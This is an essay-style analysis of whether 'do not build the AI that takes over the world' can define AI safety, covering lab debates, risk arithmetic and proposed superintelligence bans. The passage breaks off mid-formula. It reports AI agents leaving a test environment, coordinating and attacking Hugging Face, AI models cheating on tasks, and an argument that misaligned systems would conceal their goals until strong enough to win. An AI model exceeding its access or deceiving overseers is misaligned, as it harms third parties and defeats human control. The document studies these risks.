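# "Do Not Build the AI That Takes Over the World": The Rule as a Definition of AI Safety, and the Dispute over Building AI to Prevent Dangerous AI

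## The rule, the laboratories and the dispute

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Some AI safety researchers work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and a number of people there think such systems could one day end human control of the world. They build them anyway, mostly because they believe the technology is safer in their hands than in others'. Critics answer that safety means, first, not building such a system, a position summarized as "Do not build the AI that takes over the world." The dispute is over whether this rule can define AI safety, and whether anyone who takes the danger seriously may still work on the most capable AI in the hope of making a catastrophe less likely.

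The argument reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious than OpenAI, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

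Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him: "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger, who did not resign, put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for getting an AI far more capable than people to do what its makers intend, and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He thought the risk from current models was low.

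The two colleagues agreed about the danger but drew opposite conclusions about their jobs. Their disagreement raises the question of what can justify helping to build something one thinks may kill everybody.

Hubinger's figure is his personal estimate, though a summary box in The Korea Times wrongly attributes it to Anthropic. It covers AI from any source, including Anthropic and its rivals, so it does not settle whether he ought to leave. The difference between the risk if Anthropic builds AI and the risk if it stops would bear on that question. Neither man estimated that difference in the exchange, and much of the dispute is about whether it is positive or negative.

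The question matters only if the people concerned mean what they say, and many commentators doubt that they do. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the existential risks of AI in January 2026, seventeen days before the company raised $30 billion. In November the company listed its shares at a valuation of more than $2 trillion. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, calls the company's story one of "hubris presenting itself as morality".

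Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that AI experts with no tie to the companies are just as worried, and that the leaders now giving these warnings gave the same ones before they had companies to promote. Coxon says that executives play down their private fears when they talk to the press. A belief can be both sincere and profitable, so the timing of the warnings alone proves little.

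### Takeover, and why some researchers expect it

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control of the world and humans cannot regain it. Human extinction is the most publicized form, but a world where people survive and can no longer change how anything runs would also count. Takeover is therefore a broader notion than the event for which Hubinger gave a numerical estimate.

The AI that people have in mind is usually superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work and does not exist yet. The companies trying to build it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier laboratories because they train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems develop more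 capable successors, which then do the same.

People who think an AI takeover is possible argue first from the speed of AI progress. AI already does part of the work of building AI. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, Coxon said in an interview that it was strange to do so little of the programming himself. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 someone will be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself, and it will do so unaided. If that process is fast, people may have systems far more capable than they are before they know how to align them.

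A system with the wrong goals could harm people without hating them. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the physicist Max Tegmark asks the reader to imagine running a hydroelectric project and finding an anthill in the area about to be flooded. The engineer in this example has nothing against ants, but they drown because the engineer has other aims and more power.

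IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* compares telling people to "just switch it off" to telling them to beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. AlphaGo is the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. In both cases the advice is correct but useless, because the opponent would anticipate the move. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI soon, with anything like modern methods, "would be a death sentence".

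The behaviour of current systems provides some evidence for this. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In the OpenAI case, a large group of AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) was working on a set of problems inside a closed environment. According to Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the agents left that environment, coordinated with one another and searched the internet for solutions. In the process, they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

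The episode is fairly good evidence for one step in the argument, that capable systems will pursue a target by means nobody authorised. It is weak evidence for the last step, because cheating on a test does not show that agents could gain or keep control of the world. Amodei nonetheless warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te* notes that many people doubt this claim.

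It is still unclear how seizing the internet would lead to humanity being killed or left powerless, and Coxon has admitted that he finds it very hard to convey specific scenarios in which it would. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, Mudd suggests that this is partly a limit of imagination. She borrows from the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people can now produce far more than they can picture, so they may know that something could kill everyone and still not feel that it is real. That seems right about the psychology, but a danger can also be hard to picture because the account of how it would happen is missing a step.

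### The rule and the building strategy

The rule "do not build the AI that takes over the world" is a candidate definition of AI safety. Its appeal is that it concerns a decision each laboratory controls. A laboratory decides what it trains, but not what its rivals do, what governments allow or whether alignment research succeeds in time. If it thinks a planned system has a real chance of taking over the world, not building that system is the only part of the problem it fully controls. A laboratory that builds the system anyway has failed at safety, however good its research papers are.

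The rule condenses a common position, and similar statements appeared throughout the public argument of 2026. The magazine Current Affairs ran the headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. US Vice President JD Vance told the All-In Podcast, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," according to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*. Vance is an odd ally for the critics, because he told another interviewer that he sees no evidence that AI will destroy human life, as Arvinte (2026) reports in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea*. He objected that the laboratories were asking for regulation of a danger they could choose not to create. He also said that if it is already too late to prevent that danger, the response should be to build defences. Much of the case for building AI to prevent dangerous AI falls under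 that exception.

The building strategy is to develop the most capable AI oneself to make dangerous AI less likely or less harmful. The argument for it is that several companies and at least two countries are trying to build superintelligence, and one laboratory's withdrawal will not stop them. If the laboratory most worried about the danger drops out, less worried ones will take the lead, and the world will get much the same AI, built with less care. Coxon, who rejects this reasoning, summarizes it fairly in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*, saying that the people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

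Anthropic has acted on this view. In February 2026 it dropped its safety charter's pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, and argued that a pause by one company would leave less cautious rivals dominating the industry. In June it wrote that slowing recursive self-improvement would be good, but that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown let "the least cautious actors" catch up.

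The columnist in Mint objects that by this logic nothing could ever make Anthropic stop, since there will always be a less careful rival. The columnist also asks why an intelligence explosion would be any safer if it started at Anthropic.

Anthropic's leaders answer the first point by saying they would slow down if others did too. At the end of July more than 1,000 technology workers, including Amodei, called on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, and in September Amodei proposed that the industry coordinate to improve its models more slowly. This gives the strategy a stopping point, but only on the condition that others agree to stop too. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, criticised that condition, arguing that a company should not say it will be responsible only if its competitors are. On the second objection, Amodei has said that Anthropic, as "the pre-eminent company", could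 pull the rest of the industry along with it, but this is a hope about influence and does not help solve the alignment problem.

Coxon's position is less absolute than the rule. He believes no company can responsibly develop AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, but leaves open that one might do so if either were in place. In The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he calls Anthropic's course a "hubristic gamble" and says that anyone taking it should first be far more certain that no safer path exists. He thinks agreements among US laboratories have become more feasible since the Hugging Face attack, and that preventing a global race may require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He later said that going slower could reduce the risk to zero.

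### Two camps, and the people outside them

In the best-known account of this disagreement, a forum post titled *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) divides people who identify with AI safety into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members hold that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, and that their own company or country should get there first. Camp B says "don't race", because the result would be uncontrollable, give someone total power, or end in extinction.

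Tegmark cites two public statements as evidence. In 2023 people from both camps, including Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed the first, on the risk of extinction from AI. In 2025 Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the US frontier laboratories to sign the second, but none did. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until developers can build it safely and the public wants it. He also reports that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to want binding standards like those for medicines, which independent experts must approve before sale.

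Tegmark is a partisan of Camp B, and his description of the other camp reflects that. Its members might well say that they did not choose the race. His labels from 2025 also no longer fit very well, because by September 2026 Amodei and Altman were both calling for slower frontier development while running two of the companies doing it. The camps still differ on whether to keep building at the frontier while no agreement exists.

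Replies under the post distinguish between people in Camp B who would never build superintelligence and those who would wait until it is safe. The campaign groups Stop AI and PauseAI roughly represent these two views, and several commenters thought both would recommend the same actions for years to come. One commenter proposed a third group of people who are unsure whether alignment or stopping the race is more hopeless and want both to have enough resources. Another replied that hardly anyone who claims this position acts on it. An OpenAI employee declined to sign because "superintelligence" has no agreed definition and because they thought a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. A different commenter answered that the 1975 moratorium on recombinant DNA research required only a strong consensus among scientists, not a law.

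Some people reject both the laboratories' programme and MIRI's reasons for opposing it. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, argues that perfect alignment is impossible, because every mind and every society is a coalition of competing wills, and that nobody should hold absolute power, however kind. Much of the alignment debate is about whether the AI's values would be good, but on Zhou's view even a benevolent AI in charge of the world would be a defeat.

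### Those who think takeover is not a realistic danger

Others belong to neither camp because they think there is no such danger. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared this fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, doubts that self-improving AI would produce a sudden leap and expects bottlenecks that take years to clear. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Donald Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and that the Pentagon rejected Coxon's warning while a number of AI researchers backed it.

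Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot create superintelligence, that nobody knows how to, and that talk of models working it out for themselves is a way to avoid technical detail. If he is right, the rule forbids something the laboratories could not do anyway. He still opposes the building strategy and wants outside intervention against the laboratories. He says people who believe that humanity's fate rests on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. He blames the Hugging Face attack on plain negligence, saying that OpenAI took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran it with poor containment.

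His claim that superintelligence is many innovations away looks less secure than it would have a year earlier. A reader replied beneath the essay that during 2026 leading models went from scoring under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, to solving it completely. This is one reader's account of one benchmark, and even if it is right, it does not show that superintelligence is near. But progress at anything like that speed would make it harder to defend confident claims about what present methods cannot do.

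Jerry Kaplan's scepticism is less vulnerable to that kind of evidence. Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has argued that something like general intelligence may already have arrived. He told Mounk that he cannot rule out AI destroying humanity but ranks it with aliens landing tomorrow, well below biological or nuclear war. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball objects that the press treats the people who make the technology as the natural authorities on its dangers. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on British television, the interviewer's only answer was a stunned "Wow".

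Ball has a point about deference, but people outside the companies worry too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects, and the survey question, unlike Hubinger's estimate, covers disempowerment as well as extinction. Still, the survey is evidence that fear of takeover is not limited to a few Californian firms. Even if Newport or Kaplan is right about the odds, that does not help Hubinger, who has to decide what to do based on the odds he believes.

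## What the rule forbids, and whether it can define AI safety

The rule "Do not build the AI that takes over the world" would require different things of Hubinger depending on how he reads it. It can be a limit on each person's own acts, so that he must not build such an AI whatever others do. It can also be a goal for the world, that nobody builds one, in which case each person should do whatever makes that most likely. Or it can be a design standard that permits powerful AI as long as it is unable or unwilling to take over.

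These readings can lead to different choices, even among people who agree on the probabilities. Suppose a laboratory thinks that if it stays out of the race, there is a 20% chance that somebody will build an AI that takes over. If it joins, it expects the total to fall to 15%, because its research and example would make rivals more careful, but 5 of those 15 percentage points would come from its own systems. Someone who treats the rule as a goal for the world would join, because joining lowers the total risk. Someone who treats it as a limit on their own acts would stay out, because joining raises the chance that they build such an AI from zero to 5%.

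A company that follows the building strategy breaks the limit on one's own acts. It sets out to make the most capable systems in existence, does not yet know how to align much stronger ones, and accepts some chance that one of its own will take over. It defends this as serving the goal for the world, because less careful companies would otherwise lead. It can only promise to meet the design standard later, through alignment research that Hubinger himself describes as not clearly on track. Perhaps a lower total risk would justify this ethically, but it would be odd to say that the company was keeping the rule.

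The design standard also combines being unable to take over with being unwilling to, and the two need very different evidence. A laboratory can make an AI unable to take over by keeping it weak or closely confined, and can check this, at least roughly, by measuring what the system can do. Unwillingness is much harder to check. The mathematician Olle Häggström gives the usual reason in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). Almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very capable system need not care about people. Staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping its goal unchanged will help it whatever that goal is. If its goal conflicts with what people want, it also has a reason to hide the conflict until it is strong enough to win.

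A system that is unwilling to take over and one that is waiting for its chance could therefore behave alike in every test. Häggström grants that nobody has proved this theory as one proves a theorem. Still, it gives a good reason not to accept good behaviour alone as proof that a system able to take over never would.

### How much risk is too much

Nobody knows beforehand which system will take over, so nobody can tell that a laboratory has broken the literal rule until after the takeover, when it is too late for the rule to be useful. To guide decisions, the rule has to forbid building any system whose chance of taking over is higher than some number. Setting that number at zero would forbid nearly everything, because nobody can prove that a new model has no chance of taking over, but setting it high would allow the risky systems the rule was supposed to prevent.

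Even a low limit on the risk from each system does not limit the total risk. Suppose a laboratory releases a model only if the chance of takeover is at most 1%, and it makes ten releases that each carry exactly that risk. Every release is within the limit, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. That is close to the 10% that Hubinger gave as a lower bound for human extinction by AI within a decade.

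The combined risk rises as more laboratories release systems. If five laboratories each make ten releases, each with a 1% risk, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. It passes 50% at the 69th release. To keep the combined risk of ten releases at 1%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.1%.

The real risks probably overlap rather than being independent. If all ten models share one training method, and the only danger is a hidden flaw in that method, they might all be safe or all be dangerous, and the total risk could be as low as 1%. If no two of the possible failures could happen together, the total would be 10%. When the releases share a single possible flaw, surviving the first few is some evidence that the flaw is absent, but if each release is a fresh 1% gamble, surviving nine is no evidence that the tenth is safe. Successive models are also more capable, so the risk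 probably wouldn't stay at 1% for long.

A sensible limit would therefore cover the total risk over time and across all developers. One laboratory cannot keep to such a limit alone, because its rivals' releases count towards it, so the limit raises the question of how a joint halt could hold. Releases may also be the wrong thing to count, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any public release.

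The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants ministers to decide what AI risks society should accept, with technical evidence from the government's AI Security Institute and a separate regulator to enforce the result. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks, and the first is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. However, the evidence showed that they apply different thresholds and that each company judges whether its own systems pass, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

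This would take the choice away from the companies, which seems right, since most of the people a takeover would harm have no say in what a company builds. But it would not make the risk easier to measure. Engineers can estimate how often a jet engine fails because they have watched many engines fail. There has never been an AI takeover, so a figure such as 1% is somebody's judgement. A regulator who relied on an optimistic laboratory's judgement would approve the same systems the laboratory would have approved itself.

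### Dangers the rule leaves out

As a definition of AI safety, the rule leaves out a lot. For example, a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen doesn't break the rule, and neither does the company that trained the model, because neither has built an AI that takes over the world. Such misuse is a current concern, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has described rogue actors' interest in AI for attack methods and biological weapons.

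A small group of people could also use obedient AI to seize a country. The AI would be aligned in the ordinary sense, since it would be doing what its users intended, but everyone else would have lost control. Solving alignment completely might make this easier, because the plotters would no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

People could also lose control without anyone seizing power. Companies and governments might hand decisions to AI one at a time, each because the AI was cheaper or better, until people could no longer run an economy or an army without it. This would count as a takeover if people could not get control back. But nobody would have decided to build "the AI that takes over". Thousands of organisations would each have bought a slightly better product, and it is hard to say which of them the rule should have stopped.

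Häggström assigns the harms that AI already causes to AI ethics, a neighbouring field that deals with biased decisions, deepfakes, privacy and the energy that models use, among other things. AI safety, in his account, is mainly about what happens once AI can compete with humanity for control. He thinks the fields differ mostly in emphasis, although relations between them are poor. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokingly compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*.

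Häggström's account supports the rule to some extent, because it puts takeover at the centre of AI safety. Many people in AI ethics object that talk of takeover draws attention away from present harms. Häggström cites two early studies that suggest otherwise. The first used several measures of attention and resources, and found that AI ethics gained substantially over the rest of 2023 after that spring's wave of publicity about existential risk. The second was an experiment in which people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with problems in AI ethics. He considers neither conclusive, and the first could not separate the effect of the publicity from everything else that happened to AI that year. But they make it premature to say that a narrow definition of safety must deprive AI ethics of attention and resources.

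A supporter of the rule can accept that it leaves out all these dangers and still call it a minimum condition. A building code that required only that buildings not fall down would be a bad code, because people also die in fires. But good fire exits would not make a building safe if its architect expected a one-in-ten chance of collapse. On this view, the rule does not cover everything that safety involves, but a laboratory that breaks it cannot make up for that with good work on bias or misuse.

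### A takeover that turns out well

The rule also forbids a takeover that some people might welcome. If an aligned AI took control, ended war and poverty, and governed well forever, this would still be a takeover because people could not remove it. People who think, like Zhou, that nobody should hold absolute power would agree with the rule here, but someone who cares only about how well things go would object that it forbids one of the best possible outcomes. A smaller-scale case is the pivotal act, a decisive use of powerful AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, which might look much like a takeover to the people it stopped.

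AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that a large fraction of the people who develop AI hold or lean towards utilitarianism, the view that we should aim for the greatest total wellbeing of all sentient beings, and that some of them imagine a universe full of blissful AIs. Anyone who holds that view might find the loss of human control acceptable, or even see nothing bad in it.

Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think such hopes are factually mistaken. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the book's website, argues that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. According to the page, the likely result of rushing to build one is "empty and lifeless places". This argument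 does not rest on a preference for human beings, since the page also counts a strange alien civilization as valuable. If the argument is right, a good takeover is possible in principle, but present methods are unlikely to produce one, so forbidding it would lose very little. Because the argument depends on these probabilities, it would not persuade someone who thought alignment was nearly solved.

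### Other meanings of "safety"

Soares, who is among the most worried people in the field, does not much like the word "safety". He uses Yudkowsky's definition, which counts an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "safe" if deploying it has at most a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. An AGI is an AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual work.

Soares uses the 50% figure to describe how hard the problem is, and he does not mean that a coin flip would be an acceptable risk. As a safety standard it would be absurdly lax, since ten independent deployments, each with a 50% chance of killing a billion people, would give a 99.9% chance of at least one such disaster. He thinks that an AGI built with present techniques would almost certainly kill nearly everyone, and that a team able to get a useful AGI down to even odds would have solved most of alignment and could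 then reduce the risk much further. He compares this to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which engineers can usually improve. The comparison is loose, because people can run an unreliable circuit many times and take the majority answer, but they cannot do that with an AGI that may kill a billion people.

Soares stresses the word "useful" because anyone can make a safe AI by making it too weak to do much. He is interested only in systems strong enough to end the period in which someone else might build a deadly one. He complains that the word "safety" makes people forget this and attracts people who would refuse any risk, even where the benefits were clearly larger. He sees safety as part of a bigger goal, which is for AI to make the long-term future go as well as possible, and he thinks humanity should build superintelligence eventually.

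This makes it hard to treat the rule as a complete definition of AI safety. A world that never built advanced AI would satisfy the rule but fail to achieve most of what Soares cares about. The rule still matches what Soares thinks people should do now, because he expects any superintelligence built soon to take over the world.

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes safety as a recurring task. As people understand the world better, they gain more power both to improve it and to damage it, and each time they have to supply enough safety. He has in mind genetic engineering, nanotechnology and climate change as well as superintelligence. On this view, a laboratory could not finish the work of safety by cancelling one project or aligning one system.

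The rule's wording suggests a single act of restraint, but following it can also require continuing effort. If computer chips get cheaper and training methods spread, more people will be able to build a dangerous system each year. A society would then have to keep working to prevent anyone from building one, even though a single company can follow the rule by doing nothing.

A different complaint is that laboratories have kept the word "safety" but changed what they mean by it. In *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, Shapira (2026) says AI companies practise "safety through psychoanalysis". Their staff invent situations to learn about a model's personality, and examine parts of its inner workings to explain its behaviour in them. Shapira thinks this reveals the quirks of today's models but almost nothing about superintelligence.

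He argues by analogy with computers. Engineers who worked with early machines had to know how vacuum tubes behaved, because faults in the tubes affected the results. Someone predicting what a modern program will do can ignore the electricity in the transistors, because the hardware is now so reliable. Shapira expects that once AI systems are much better than people at bringing about whatever outcome they aim for, the quirks of earlier systems will likewise no longer help anyone predict what they will do. He says people need to know what a superintelligence that does what we want would look like, and that they have made very little progress on this question.

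A reader commented under the essay that it relies too much on the analogy, and offered a version with explicit premises. In that version, a sufficiently capable system is a general tool for achieving goals, and people can direct it at almost any goal. If so, the safety problem lies in the tool and the goal it is given, and a pleasant personality has little to do with either. This argument is clearer, though researchers still dispute its first premise.

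The charge seems partly fair. A chatbot that refuses to insult its users is a better product, and a laboratory that reports this as progress on safety could mislead people who take the word to mean protection from extinction. But some research on today's systems bears directly on whether people could control stronger ones. The AI Security Institute has studied how models cheat, meaning that they do things outside their task or against its stated rules. The institute suggests that cheating by more capable models could be harder to detect and do more damage, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This research gives warning of the problem but does not provide a way to solve it.

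### The rule as law

People can argue about safety without agreeing on what the word means, but a criminal law needs a definition. Campaigners and legislators have tried to write one since the October 2025 statement that Tegmark put to the chief executives. The statement called for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a US bill. A developer could learn from this when the ban might end, but not whether it covers a particular system, and Gizmodo says "superintelligence" has no clear-cut definition.

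Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced a more precise version of the rule on 8 September 2026, in his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, the non-profit that drafted the bill, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that it is the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. ControlAI's own draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists these as the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police.

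This definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what the system or its owners want. It would cover a perfectly obedient AI that a few people could use to overthrow the government, a case the rule's usual wording misses. It would also cover a kind and well-aligned AI with the same abilities. An AI could meet the design standard by being either unable or unwilling to take over, but the bill accepts only inability.

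ControlAI has not always drawn the line there. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, about Sobel's earlier proposal for emergency powers to shut AI down, defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously" compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability. Miotti describes it as swarms of AI systems "which no human can control". A laboratory could respond to either description by claiming that its own system was under control, but the newer wording rules out that defence.

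If such a law contained only the main definition, a developer probably couldn't know in advance that it was about to break it. The developer would have to predict whether a system that did not exist yet could get past the army and the police. The draft therefore also prohibits steps towards superintelligence. It lists four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into doing serious harm, acquiring money on a large scale, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A system counts as having one of these only if it can use the skill with little real human direction. Anyone who deliberately sets out to materially improve such a skill commits an offence, for which the maximum sentence is life in prison. A company would face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

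Developers who have no such intention could still be guilty of recklessness if their work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence and a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have gone ahead. Under ControlAI's draft, a court would presume a substantial risk once the work had materially improved a precursor skill. An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would consider it meaningful. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering the training data. They could name tests and thresholds, but the results would count as evidence, not conclusive proof.

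A company that trained a model to break into networks autonomously would know that it was in breach. A company that trained a model to be better at programming in general might not know, because programming skill carries over to hacking and the company might find out how much only after training. The draft would address this by requiring developers to identify and manage abilities that carry over. It also allows a defence, but only for individuals who had no intention of taking part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

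This partly solves the threshold problem, because people can measure how well a model breaks into computers but not the chance that it will take over the world. However, the law would forbid a lot of AI that would never take over anything. It would also fail to prevent some ways of losing control, because a society can become dependent on AI that is bad at hacking and manipulation.

The draft makes it a separate offence to intentionally pursue automated AI research, the basis of recursive self-improvement. The offence applies when an AI system helps determine the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory might therefore stay within the law by having someone approve every stage. This approval would provide little oversight if the AI produced plans faster than anyone could read them.

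The draft also removes the building strategy's main defences. A developer charged with intentional development could not plead that it meant to bring benefits or that it followed a voluntary safety code. In a recklessness case, the court would consider any extra precautions except those meant to manage the risks of superintelligence once it exists, so a company's alignment research would probably not help it. These provisions treat the rule as a limit on a developer's own acts, with prison as a penalty. Another part of the draft also treats it as a goal for the world, by obliging the government to seek a worldwide ban.

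The American equivalent, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is broader. It defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system need meet only one. The first definition, which is close to the rule, covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This second definition could cover systems that pose little danger of takeover, and it might even cover systems that companies already sell. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Senator Sanders announced the bill the day OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

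The US bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The pause would cover systems whose training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control of Congress*. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, sets the threshold for "advanced" AI ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to Congress Docket's summary. Developers can easily estimate this number before training starts, from the size of the model and the amount of training data. But they can't tell from it whether a model is dangerous, and better methods could produce a dangerous model with less computing. The proposals that developers could follow most easily are therefore the least closely tied to takeover.

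None of these bills had become law by late 2026. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the British government declined to support Sobel's bill on the day he presented it, although it was looking at narrower measures. A week later, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November, but it was unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Landes reports that both versions of the US bill were still in committee after the November elections, in which the Democrats won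 both houses of Congress.

Burnham has since moved closer to the campaigners' view of the danger. At the end of November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham called on all nations to accept the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails that he wants other countries to agree on, including independent checks on developers and the ability to step in when an AI goes wrong. Under this approach, the rule is a design standard, and laboratories could keep building AI as long as people stayed in control of it.

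## The argument for building frontier AI to make it safer

Burnham's guardrails would permit laboratories to keep building. Some of the people who fear a takeover go further. They think they ought to build the most capable AI because it is dangerous, and that the world would be less safe if they stopped. Anthropic and Dario Amodei have explained this reasoning in several essays since 2023. None of the essays sets it out as a formal argument, but together they rely on five premises:

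1. Other companies and countries will build powerful AI whether or not a careful company does.
2. A catastrophe is less likely if a careful developer is at the frontier than if only careless ones are.
3. Research on making powerful AI safe requires the most capable models.
4. A leading company can influence how its rivals behave and what laws governments pass.
5. A company that stops building loses its lead, its access to such models and its influence.

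If all this is true, a company that worries about AI takeover seems to have a good reason to build frontier AI itself.

The emphasis of the argument has changed. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the need to study frontier models is a major reason the company exists. By 2026 Amodei was writing more about rivals and foreign governments. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He describes Anthropic's course as a middle way. The company would show that it could build carefully and still succeed commercially, and so get AI companies to compete on safety in a "race to the top".

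The benefits he has in mind include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who expects that might accept a slightly higher risk of takeover in return. But the company would then be building AI for the cures, and could no longer say it was doing so to make AI safer.

### When joining the race lowers the risk

All five premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because a careful laboratory that joins the frontier may make everyone else go faster. Whether its entry helps depends on four quantities. Let r_o be the risk of a takeover if others lead, and r_c the risk if the careful laboratory leads. Let s be the chance that entering puts it in the lead, and d the added risk from speeding everyone up.

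If the laboratory stays out, the risk is r_o. If it enters, the risk is s × r_c + (1 − s) × r_o + d, which is the same as r_o − s(r_o − r_c) + d. Entry therefore lowers the risk only if

s(r_o − r_c) > d

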